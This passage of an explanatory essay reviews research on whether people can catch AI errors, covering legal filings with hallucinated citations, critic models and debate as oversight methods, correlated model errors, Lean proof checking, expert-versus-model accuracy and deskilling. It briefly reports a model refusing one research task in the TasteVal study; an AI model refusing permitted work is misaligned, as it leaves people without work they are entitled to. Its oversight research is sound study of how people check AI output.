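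Participants with above-average AI literacy identified about 3.8 of these five appliances, and the others about 3.4. Knowledge of home energy made no significant difference. One passage in the paper reports the opposite result for AI literacy, but according to both the group averages and the conclusion, more AI-literate participants did better.

The result is fragile because the researchers compared the groups on 20 measures and found a significant difference on only one. If the groups did not really differ and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be

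1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

The study also gave knowledge of the field little chance to help. It assessed that knowledge with questions such as whether people were responsible for their utility bills, which is far from professional experience. Participants could not see the raw data during the conversation, so even a knowledgeable person could not check GPT-4o's calculations.

Jung and colleagues describe three conversations in detail, which show what knowledge of home energy can add to AI literacy. One participant had high AI literacy but knew little about home energy. This participant asked several follow-up questions about electricity rates and likely savings, but never questioned GPT-4o's recommendations, which did not match its own analysis of the data. The final list matched only 20% of the researchers' solution. Another participant, who scored highly on both AI literacy and home energy knowledge,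 rejected a suggestion about the refrigerator, proposed ceiling fans, and asked whether running the pool pump less would affect the water. That list matched the solution completely. A third participant scored low on both and sent only two short prompts, but still matched 80% because GPT-4o's first answer happened to be good. The researchers chose these cases for contrast, so they don't show how often such outcomes occur.

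The other study, Ma, Koedinger and Wu's *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2026), followed 36 graduate students through a course in data science for product managers. Some had degrees in computer science and others had backgrounds in fields such as journalism or music. All could use Google's Gemini, which was built into the notebooks where they did their homework. The students rated their own technical experience, experience with language models and communication skills.

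Only technical experience predicted grades. Each extra point on the technical experience scale went with a grade about six points higher (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.9, calculated from the published standard error). Each extra point of experience with language models went with a grade three points lower, but that could be chance (interval −8.5 to 2.4). In an earlier set of 15-minute exercises, technically experienced students did better than novices when nobody had AI, but not reliably better when everyone did. Gemini may have made up for missing experience in short tasks but not in longer ones.

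Grades reflect much more than catching errors, but the students' logs show how they dealt with a common mistake by Gemini. It often did not have access to the column names in the students' data, so it wrote code for columns that did not exist. The program then stopped with an error message, so the students knew something was wrong. One experienced student looked at the table, saw that the column was called "#total_players" rather than "total_players", and corrected the code. A novice told Gemini not to use columns that didn't exist, pasted in the error message, tried several other wordings and gave up.

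Better knowledge of AI, specifically that Gemini couldn't see the table, could also have prevented the novice's mistake. The instructor had explained this in a 90-minute demonstration, but some students still assumed it could. After the demonstration, students wrote clearer prompts and included more of the necessary context, but they took fewer than half of their apparent opportunities to ask Gemini to explain code, explain errors or criticise a result. Ma and colleagues could not separate the effect of the demonstration from that of extra time, because students had 15 minutes for each task beforehand and two weeks for each assignment afterwards.

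The two studies' results may differ because of what participants could check. The students could see the data and the code, so those with technical experience could compare Gemini's work with the evidence. In the home-energy study, participants couldn't see GPT-4o's analysis and could judge only whether its advice sounded sensible. If this explanation is right, experience in a field helps most when the reviewer can see the material behind an answer. But both studies were small and relied on self-ratings, so chance could also explain the difference.

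### From doubt to correction

To correct an error, a person has to doubt the answer, follow up on that doubt, and find out whether it was justified. The evidence that AI fluency helps is strongest for following up. Even a two-hour workshop taught pupils to ask again when an answer was inadequate, and the data-science students learned to give Gemini the information it lacked.

Fluency can also give users some reasons to doubt an answer. A user who knows that an assistant can't see a file will distrust what it writes about the contents, whatever the subject. But knowing how the tool works wouldn't lead a user to question the shoulder blade in particular, because the model wasn't missing a file and its answer had no obvious gap. None of these studies shows that fluent users are better at noticing a confident factual error in a field they don't know.

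Routine checking could make up for this, but not everyone checks. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), people searched for information using a chatbot and had fact-checking tools available. Some always checked its answers, while others never did. A warmer chatbot led people to agree with more of its incorrect answers. People who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, although they may also have been more careful in other ways.

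Yazan and colleagues attribute the decision to check mainly to characteristics of the user, so it is unclear how much a course can change it. Training that got people who never check to do so routinely could help them catch many errors, even if it didn't give them a nurse's ability to spot a misplaced electrode. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils only two days after the workshop, too soon to know whether the new habits would last.

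## Checks that need little expertise: court citations, second models and proof checkers

Some checks give a result that anyone can understand. A person who knows nothing about surgery can look up where a return electrode goes, and a person who can't program can see whether a program crashes. If checks like these caught most errors, a novice who ran them wouldn't need years in the field or much skill with AI. Court filings are a good test of this, because a cited case either exists or doesn't, and judges publish what they find.

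### Lawyers who did not look

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023 the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. According to Charlotin's public database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers stood by the cases when the court and the other side questioned them, and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

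Damien Charlotin, the legal researcher who keeps the database, had found 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to the nonprofit Free Law Project's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The quarterly count has fallen during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem. But the database includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, so it can't show how many false citations got through.

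Experienced lawyers made the same mistake in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over the payment of legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The plaintiffs' firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, is one of the most prominent in Delaware, and the lawyer who signed the brief was one of its directors, according to Steptoe's *Courts Are Sanctioning Lawyers Who Use AI Carelessly*. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer also chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, the AI search tool used to help draft the brief.

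The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, described the events in a 1 July 2026 order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026). The plaintiffs filed the brief on 22 January. Five days later, the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that nobody had verified the AI's output, blamed a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected brief. It removed the quotation marks from the false statements of law but kept the statements.

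The defendants then listed the errors that remained. On 29 January the plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the cited authorities were real and supported the arguments, and complained that the defendants should have raised the matter privately first. Will disagreed on both points. She wrote that the duty to check was "nondelegable", so a lawyer could not pass it to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. In November she fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). The plaintiffs had by then won the ruling they wrote the brief for, so they may not have needed the false law.

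An easy check only helps if someone does it, and the case shows that seniority and an official role in AI don't guarantee that anyone will. It doesn't show that experienced lawyers can't recognise a false citation, since the lawyer who signed the brief may never have looked at the citations closely. Brinsa reports that a junior lawyer and a paralegal were responsible for checking them.

Some lawyers skip the check because they think the software has already done it. Lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that eight court filings had cited nonexistent authorities. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the lawyer who used the AI believed that it was connected to the firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal database, and that it checked its own citations. AI fluency would have helped here, because the mistake was about what the tool did. But legal research tools that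 do retrieve real documents can still hallucinate, at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

A law firm can have software look up every citation before a brief goes out, so the check doesn't depend on anyone's diligence. Free Law Project offers a service that compares the citations in a document with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. A procedure like this can replace legal judgement almost completely in detecting cases that don't exist.

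### When the case is real

A lookup would not have caught one of the errors that remained in the Delaware brief, because the cited case exists. The brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that people who manage a company on others' behalf nearly always have a financial stake aligned with it. Will found that principle nowhere in the case, which is about using corporate funds for personal benefit.

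A reader probably wouldn't need legal training to notice this mismatch. A patient reader could go through the opinion and see that it never mentions the principle. A false quotation is even easier to catch, because a text search will show that the words aren't there. Other mismatches do take legal training to spot. A court may mention a principle only to reject it, or may discuss it in a passage that wasn't necessary to the decision and so doesn't bind later courts. A person who doesn't know these distinctions could find the right words in the opinion and conclude that the citation was sound.

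In a 2025 case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places in one filing where lawyers had misquoted an authority or cited one that did not support the point or came from the wrong jurisdiction. The court then waited for the opposing lawyers' response, which flagged only one quotation. Those lawyers had good reason to attack the filing, though they may have noticed the other errors and thought them not worth mentioning. A reader has to know which courts' decisions count in the case to see that a citation comes from the wrong jurisdiction.

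Hicks describes two other kinds of mistake. A model may rely on a real case that a later court has overturned, which lawyers detect with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each decision. A model may also make a weak argument, for instance by conceding a point the client didn't need to give up. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes did this or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. No database can expose such an error, because every case in the brief may be real and correctly described, so Hicks recommends a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

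The citator also shows that when a procedure replaces the user's judgement, the expertise goes into building the procedure. Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it against a collection of good and bad law that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped to assemble. A novice who uses the finished tool won't need to know which decisions are still good law.

### Second opinions from other models

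Where there is nothing to look up, a user can ask another model, most simply by having it list what is wrong with the first answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to do this for computer code. This critic found more bugs than OpenAI's paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. Reviewers who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms. Most of the suspected bugs therefore came from the critic, while people who could program helped to decide which were real.

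*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a more elaborate method. Two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Each tries to win by exposing flaws in the other's case, so the judge only has to recognise flaws that a debater has pointed out. The method rests on the hope that a lie will usually be harder to defend than to refute. The BCG consultants who questioned GPT-4 had no second model arguing against it.

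Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran an early experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), in which people answered questions about short stories they weren't allowed to read. Each question had two possible answers. Debaters could read the story and quote from it, and software marked the quotations that matched the text. People who judged a debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw only the question and the two answers.

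That is a large gain for people with no knowledge of the subject, but the task suited the method because the story contained everything needed to answer, and the marked quotations gave the judges evidence they could rely on. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models as judges and tried a wider range of tasks. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, such as mathematics, results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone.

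*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate helps people judge disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Participants had help from either two debating models or one adviser that argued for a single answer. Debate improved their accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. This task is closer to how people use chatbots than the short stories were, but the benefit was smaller. People who heard a debate judged about 70% of the COVID-19 claims correctly, so they would still need other checks.

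### When the second model makes the same mistake

Checking an answer with a second model adds little if both models tend to be wrong about the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Similar training text is a likely cause.

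Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and a user compares each output with the answer of a second model that also gets 50 wrong. If the errors were independent, the second model would be wrong on only two or three of the 50 outputs the first model got wrong. It would give the same wrong answer on perhaps one of them, so nearly all of the first model's errors would show up as disagreements.

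Now suppose the second model is wrong on half of those 50, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of that half. The number of errors that the comparison misses is then

50 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 15.

The user would see two models agree on these 15 wrong answers and would probably trust the answers more. The comparison would still expose the other 35 errors, but it would also raise 25 false alarms, where the first model was right and the second wrong. So 35 of the 60 disagreements would be justified, a much better rate than the EduPanel raters' 22 out of 117. Apart from the 60%, these numbers are invented, but they suggest that comparing models can be worthwhile even when their errors overlap substantially.

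The user then has to settle the 60 disagreements. A lookup will settle some. For others, a novice has two confident explanations and no way to choose between them, which is the problem Goldman described with two experts. The traffic light that warned doctors about ChatGPT's advice was a second opinion of this kind, but the doctors could rely on their medical training when the light was red.

Debate has a related weakness. With a debater assigned to each answer, one always argues for the correct answer, but it will argue badly if it shares the other's factual errors. If neither model had learned that return electrodes should not go over bone, the debater arguing against the shoulder blade would have to rely on weaker objections, and the judge might reasonably find them unconvincing.

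### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have a program confirm every step, so the check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Lean is the most widely used of these programs for new mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, checked in Lean, that VP ≠ VNP. This statement, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, had been open since 1979.

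It concerns two formulas that look almost the same. For a table of numbers with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, they are

determinant = *ad* − *bc*, permanent = *ad* + *bc*.

For a larger table, both formulas multiply one number from each row, never using a column twice, and combine the products from every possible choice. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts some of them. A table with 20 rows and 20 columns has about 2.4 billion billion such products. A known shortcut computes the determinant in only a few thousand steps. For the permanent, the work roughly doubles with each added row even with the best known method, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains.

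VP is roughly the class of formulas that a modest number of additions and multiplications can compute, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. Leslie Valiant conjectured that the two differ, which means that some formulas in VNP have no shortcut like the determinant's. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 新智元, reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models both proved this. Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). OpenAI's Lean proof is 440,000 lines long, according to 新智元.

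Few people could review 73,000 lines without losing concentration, but Lean can check them all. Its core is a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the basic axioms and earlier steps. An author can tell Lean to assume something without proof, but a single command lists all such assumptions. The kernel would reject the false lemma that Glickenstein worried about, even in a proof that reads well, because it checks only the formal steps and not the prose.

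Lean can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one people wanted. Suppose the file's definition of a calculation had accidentally left out multiplication. Nobody can compute a permanent by addition alone, so the theorem would be true and easy to prove but worthless, and Lean would still certify it. A person therefore has to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on, and confirm that the file uses "calculation", "modest number" and the other terms as mathematicians do.

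This takes some knowledge of the subject. Claude's theorem covers every field, which in mathematics means any number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In some fields 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute. The proof therefore needs a different formula for those fields, as 新智元 points out. A reader who didn't know this might mistake the change for a trick, or might not notice if an author had swapped in an easier formula.

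Even so, the expert now has to read only a short list of definitions and one statement instead of following a 70-page argument. Someone could also use Lean to prove that Anthropic's and OpenAI's formal statements are equivalent. That would expose a mistake in one company's statement unless the other company had made the same mistake.

A Lean check also doesn't show how useful a theorem is. Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, called the results a powerful tool for studying how hard problems are, but said researchers still had to find out how widely the tool applies, according to a Chinese news report (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*).

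Most work has no formal statement to check. The nearest equivalent in an office is a test, such as running a program on examples with known answers. A test covers only the chosen examples, while a proof covers every case, but both depend on a person choosing the right thing to check. In the Microsoft-funded study, for instance, the usual tests could not expose label leakage.

### Errors by what exposes them

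| What exposes the error | Examples | What the user must know | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | An invented case, an altered quotation, an electrode over bone | Which source to consult | A real source that doesn't support the claim |
| Running a test | Code that crashes, a false step in a formal proof | What the test ought to measure | A mistake in the test or the formal statement |
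| Second opinion | A bug that a critic points out, an answer that another model disputes | How to settle the disagreement | Mistakes that both sources make |
| Knowledge of the field | A needless concession, a case that doesn't bind the court | The subject, and often the particular client or patient | What the expert overlooks |

An error can belong in more than one row. For example, the nurse recognises the misplaced electrode, and the manager can look it up. Looking up every court citation takes little effort because software can do it. Looking up everything in a market analysis takes much more when every paragraph rests on several unstated assumptions. Experts have a different problem in the last row, where they sometimes reject an AI's answer that is right.

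Errors also move up the table as people build tools to catch what once took expertise. Spotting an overturned case used to take a well-read lawyer, but a citator can now find it. Developers can also build these tools into the models. Free Law Project already lets several AI assistants search its records directly, so they can look up real cases. Models with this access should produce fewer of the errors that a lookup would catch. The remaining errors may be fewer, but a larger share may be of the kind that Hicks assigns to a lawyer who knows the case.

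## When the model is right and the expert is wrong

Rejecting a correct AI answer is also an error, and as models improve, more of the answers that experts doubt turn out to be right.

### Physicists who had to correct their own solutions

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty much longer. The agents could search the web and run code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, for an average of under $3 each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web search, both models solved 46. The researchers ran each test only once, so small differences mean little.

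Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong for differing from the specialists' solutions. When the researchers consulted the specialists, those solutions turned out to contain subtle errors. After the specialists corrected them, Astra's answer proved right in every one of these cases.

The answers were mostly numbers that nobody could guess, so two calculations that reach the same answer are probably both right. But a specialist who rechecks a solution after hearing that Astra disagrees is not working independently. The rechecking would also miss any problem where the specialist and the model made the same mistake. Some specialists had used AI tools on their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

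Physicists at Yale found many more correct answers that had been marked wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited six sets of test questions. On three of them, they examined 152 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed at every attempt. They blamed the grading or the question in 148 cases and the model in only four. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the same quantity written as √6P/18.

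Most of those failures came from software and answer keys rather than anyone's intuition. In both studies it took physicists to recognise that the model was right, and a novice with the answer key would have kept marking correct answers wrong.

Experts can still easily catch some models' errors. In one of Chandra and colleagues' problems, two weaker models took formulas for five dimensions from a published paper and used them unchanged in four, a mistake that an expert would notice at once. Opus's errors were subtler. For example, it once used the starting conditions from a related paper instead of those in the question. Better models therefore leave experts with fewer errors to find, but those errors are harder to see.

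### Choosing which experiment to run

Calculation has rules, so we may learn little about tacit knowledge from a machine's success at it. Researchers use "taste" to mean something less explicit, the ability to pick good problems, design useful experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the last two on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as improving the data used to train a language model.

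The person or model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one AI chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each.

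Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach some score, a model with that advantage would need about 17. An average run cost $282 with Opus and $9,123 with an expert, and most of the difference was the expert's pay. The 2.3 is an average over seven problems, because Opus refused to attempt the eighth, and results varied enormously between problems.

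Opus had not spent years in a laboratory, so the result counts against the idea that only long personal practice can produce this kind of judgement. But the problems suited fast learning because each proposed solution received a reliable score, usually within ten minutes. That is close to the regular cues and prompt feedback that reliable intuition requires. In a separate test on four problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores from an earlier model, Opus 5.0. Its efficiency relative to the experts, who had seen their scores, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, but most jobs don't provide a score every few minutes.

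The experts were better at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the strongest human attempts, the expert first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The experts' advantage isn't necessarily tacit, though, because a developer could describe their habit in one sentence of the model's instructions.

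Choosing a problem worth solving, which TasteVal doesn't cover, may depend more on tacit knowledge. Chandra and colleagues say agents lack physicists' taste in problems and dwell on details that people find uninteresting, but this is their impression and they didn't measure it. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in any of the 540 model submissions they classified, or in the human submissions, so originality didn't distinguish the models from the humans.

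TasteVal shows that an expert who vetoes a model's proposed experiment because it feels wrong may be rejecting the better plan. But it also didn't ask anyone to review a model's work, so it is only indirect evidence about catching errors.

### Doctors who scored below the model

In late 2023, Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. The doctors who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, hardly more than those who couldn't, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without AI (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

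Neither experience nor familiarity with AI clearly helped doctors benefit from GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 made no reliable difference to the scores of trainees or fully qualified doctors. Doctors who used language models more than once a month gained about five points with GPT-4 and the others gained nothing, but that five-point gain could easily be due to chance (interval −7 to 16).

The trial can't show how often the doctors saw the right diagnosis and rejected it. They may have asked poor questions and never received the answer that GPT-4 gave on its own, when the researchers supplied the whole case and a carefully developed prompt. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations. The scoring may also have favoured the model. Graders gave points for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which GPT-4 can do at length in seconds. The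 doctors had about nine minutes per case and may have known more than they wrote down.

Other trials found a clearer benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors made patient-care decisions that often had no single right answer, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. The AI-trained doctors in Pakistan also scored much higher with GPT-4o. If poor prompting was the problem in the first trial, training is one remedy. Another is to build the prompting into the tool, as *From Tool to Teammate* did with a version of GPT-4 designed to work through a diagnosis with a clinician.

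### Where the public lost the right answer

A larger experiment at Oxford examined whether a model's correct answers reached its users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems they might face at home. Participants had to name conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

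| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People using the models were worse at naming a relevant condition than the comparison group, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. People were about equally good at choosing what to do, with or without a model.

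Much of the loss came before the model had suggested anything. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out necessary information. AI fluency should help, since supplying context is a large part of good prompting. But people who don't know which symptoms matter may leave out the important one even if they prompt well.

The other half of the loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. The problem was more that they failed to recognise which suggestion was right than that they overruled the model.

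These were 2024 models, and newer ones may ask better questions. But Bean and colleagues found that neither exam scores nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well real people would do. A better model therefore won't necessarily lead to better decisions.

### Right once, but not every time

Users also need to know whether a model that answers correctly once will do so again. Two of the Oxford participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

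Current models still have a milder form of this problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, 16 answers in all.

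If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right in only 0.97^16 ≈ 61% of the groups. The higher figure means that mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, so asking again would not expose those errors.

Individual people correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, from which the researchers later made variants. The best models scored higher, even though Kelly and colleagues had picked questions that some model failed and kept only those that at least three of four people had solved. People did worst on mathematical and logical questions and best on pictures, while the models did the reverse. A person who disagrees with a model about the number of mugs in a picture is therefore more likely to be right than one who disagrees about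 a logic puzzle.

### When overriding the model pays

Overriding the model helps when the person is more likely than the model to be right when they disagree. The person's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this, because the two may agree on most of the cases the person gets right.

Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 questions and a person on 800, and their errors are independent. The person alone is right on 40 questions, the model alone on 190, and both are wrong on 10. Someone who overrode the model in every disagreement would end up with their own score of 800. To improve on the model, the person has to choose which disagreements to act on:

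gain = overrides where only the person was right − overrides where only the model was right.

Suppose the person overrides the model only when sure, on 30 of the 40 questions and 20 of the 190. This corrects 30 answers and introduces 20 errors, so the score rises by 10 to 960. The same habit would lower the score with a better model.

| Model's score alone | Only the person right | Only the model right | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Score after overrides |
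|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 40 | 190 | 30 | 20 | 960 |
| 990 | 8 | 198 | 6 | 21 | 975 |

The person in the second row is as good at the subject as before, and feels sure just as often. In general, if the person is right with probability *h* and the model with probability *m*, the person must feel sure more than

*m*(1 − *h*) ÷ *h*(1 − *m*)

times as often when right as when the model is right. The threshold is 4.75 for the first model and 24.75 for the second. This person feels sure about seven times as often, which is enough for the first model only. With the second, they should override only when they are far surer than that.

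In Chanda and colleagues' study, an AI system called CORA advised dermatology doctors. CORA's accuracy works out at 87.5%, while the doctors' final answers were 82.6% accurate, so they would have done better by always adopting its answer. Doctors who rejected CORA's answer were right 23 times and wrong 33, even when they had found that none of its sources supported it. Checking the sources still helped, because doctors who rejected its answer when a source seemed to support it were right only 8 times and wrong 28.

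Counting errors this way treats them all as equally serious. When an unnecessary override has almost no downside, as when a nurse moves a return electrode from the shoulder blade to a large muscle, overriding can be worthwhile even if the advice is probably right.

A person can also treat a disagreement as a reason to check, as Chandra and colleagues did when they went back to the specialists. Even people who shouldn't override the model on their own authority can do this. Suppose the person who is right on 800 questions checks every disagreement with the first model. If the two never give the same wrong answer, 240 checks will expose all 50 of the model's errors. A novice who is right on only 300 questions would need 715 checks to find them, and might as well check everything. Both would first have to answer all 1,000 questions without the model, which people who use AI to save time are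 unlikely to do.

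## How working with AI affects the training of new experts

Most people who can check AI output learned how by doing the work without AI. They wrote routine code, read ordinary scans or drafted memos for a senior colleague to correct, and AI can now do much of that work. If reliable intuition takes years of practice with quick feedback, people who get less practice may become worse at catching errors, however fluent they are with AI. The junior consultants at BCG wanted managers to review AI output, but that works only as long as there are managers who know what to look for.

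### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how AI affects learning on the job. The 52 participants were programmers who wrote Python every week and had tried AI coding assistants, but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs, one of them a timer that counted off the seconds while other functions ran. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which would write a complete and correct solution on request.

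Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI. They had to explain concepts, read code and find errors, because Shen and Tamkin wanted to measure the skills people need to supervise AI-written code.

Programmers who had used AI averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap, calculated from the published significance level, runs from 4 to 30 points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors during the task and had to fix them themselves. The gap also appeared among people with seven or more years of coding experience. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Everyone in that group completed both programs, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

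Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
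| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway. Still, the seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the programmers without AI, which suggests that using AI need not prevent learning. The table also casts doubt on iteration as a sign of AI fluency. Anthropic's fluency index counts it as one, but the people who kept sending their code back for repairs learned least and took longest.

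The quiz came straight after the task, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would last or grow over years of work. Developers report changes in their ordinary work that could have a similar effect. In a survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), they said that with AI they read less documentation, stepped through code with a debugger less often, and talked through fewer problems with colleagues. They also said they received less feedback and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before, so they may still be getting some of the practice that Shen and Tamkin's AI group missed.

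### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

Existing experts might lose skill too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who examine the bowel with a camera at four Polish centres and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced a program that marks possible growths on the screen, and turned it on or off depending on the date. This let the researchers compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the program arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

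Before the doctors began using the program, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed. The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in ways the records didn't capture. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest drops, which would happen if those rates had been partly luck.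 *Augmentation or erosion* mentions seasonal variation as another possible cause.

With the program switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is lower than their rate before they had any AI, though the difference could be chance. If the program helps and the doctors had only lost unaided skill, the rate with AI should have been at least as high as before, which suggests that something else had also changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials comparing examinations with and without AI may exaggerate AI's benefit because the doctors' unaided work has got worse.

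Three months is a short time for doctors with decades of practice to lose a skill. If AI did cause the drop, a lapse in attention seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors may become less focused and less motivated when they are used to having help. The doctors in the study found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

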